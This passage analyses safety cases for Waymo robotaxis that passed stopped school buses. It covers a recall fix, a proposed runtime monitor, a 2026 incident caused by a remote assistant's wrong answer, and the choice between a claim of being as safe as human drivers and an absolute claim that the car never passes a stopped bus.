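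The record does not include Waymo's internal safety case, so nobody outside the company can tell which claims it contained. A review limited to the school-bus rule would have missed the fault, because the update had not changed that rule. The engineers needed to trace which decisions used the new predictions and repeat the school-bus tests on the whole car. They could also have given the invariant priority over the feature that clears the way for other vehicles, as the eventual fix did.

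A runtime monitor for the invariant could have stopped the car from moving while its sensors detected the signals. This would probably have prevented cases where the car recognised the bus but proceeded anyway. If the car had failed to detect the signals, the monitor would have let it drive past.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials in Austin, Texas, had counted at least three more incidents after Waymo installed the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

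Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop. Waymo's Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. A developer has to choose whether the top claim of its safety case is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver or that the car never passes a stopped bus. The first claim could be true even if the car sometimes passes a stopped bus, but a single case makes the second false. For a rule that protects children crossing the road, the regulator may not accept a comparison with human drivers.

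The January incident also appears to have had a different cause from the incidents in the recall. The car had stopped and asked for help, so correcting its priorities could not have prevented the mistake. A safety case for this design needs a separate claim that remote assistants answer such questions correctly, and an indicator for that claim, such as how often their answers contradict the video. It also needs a rule for what the car does when an assistant answers "No" but the car's sensors still detect a stop arm.
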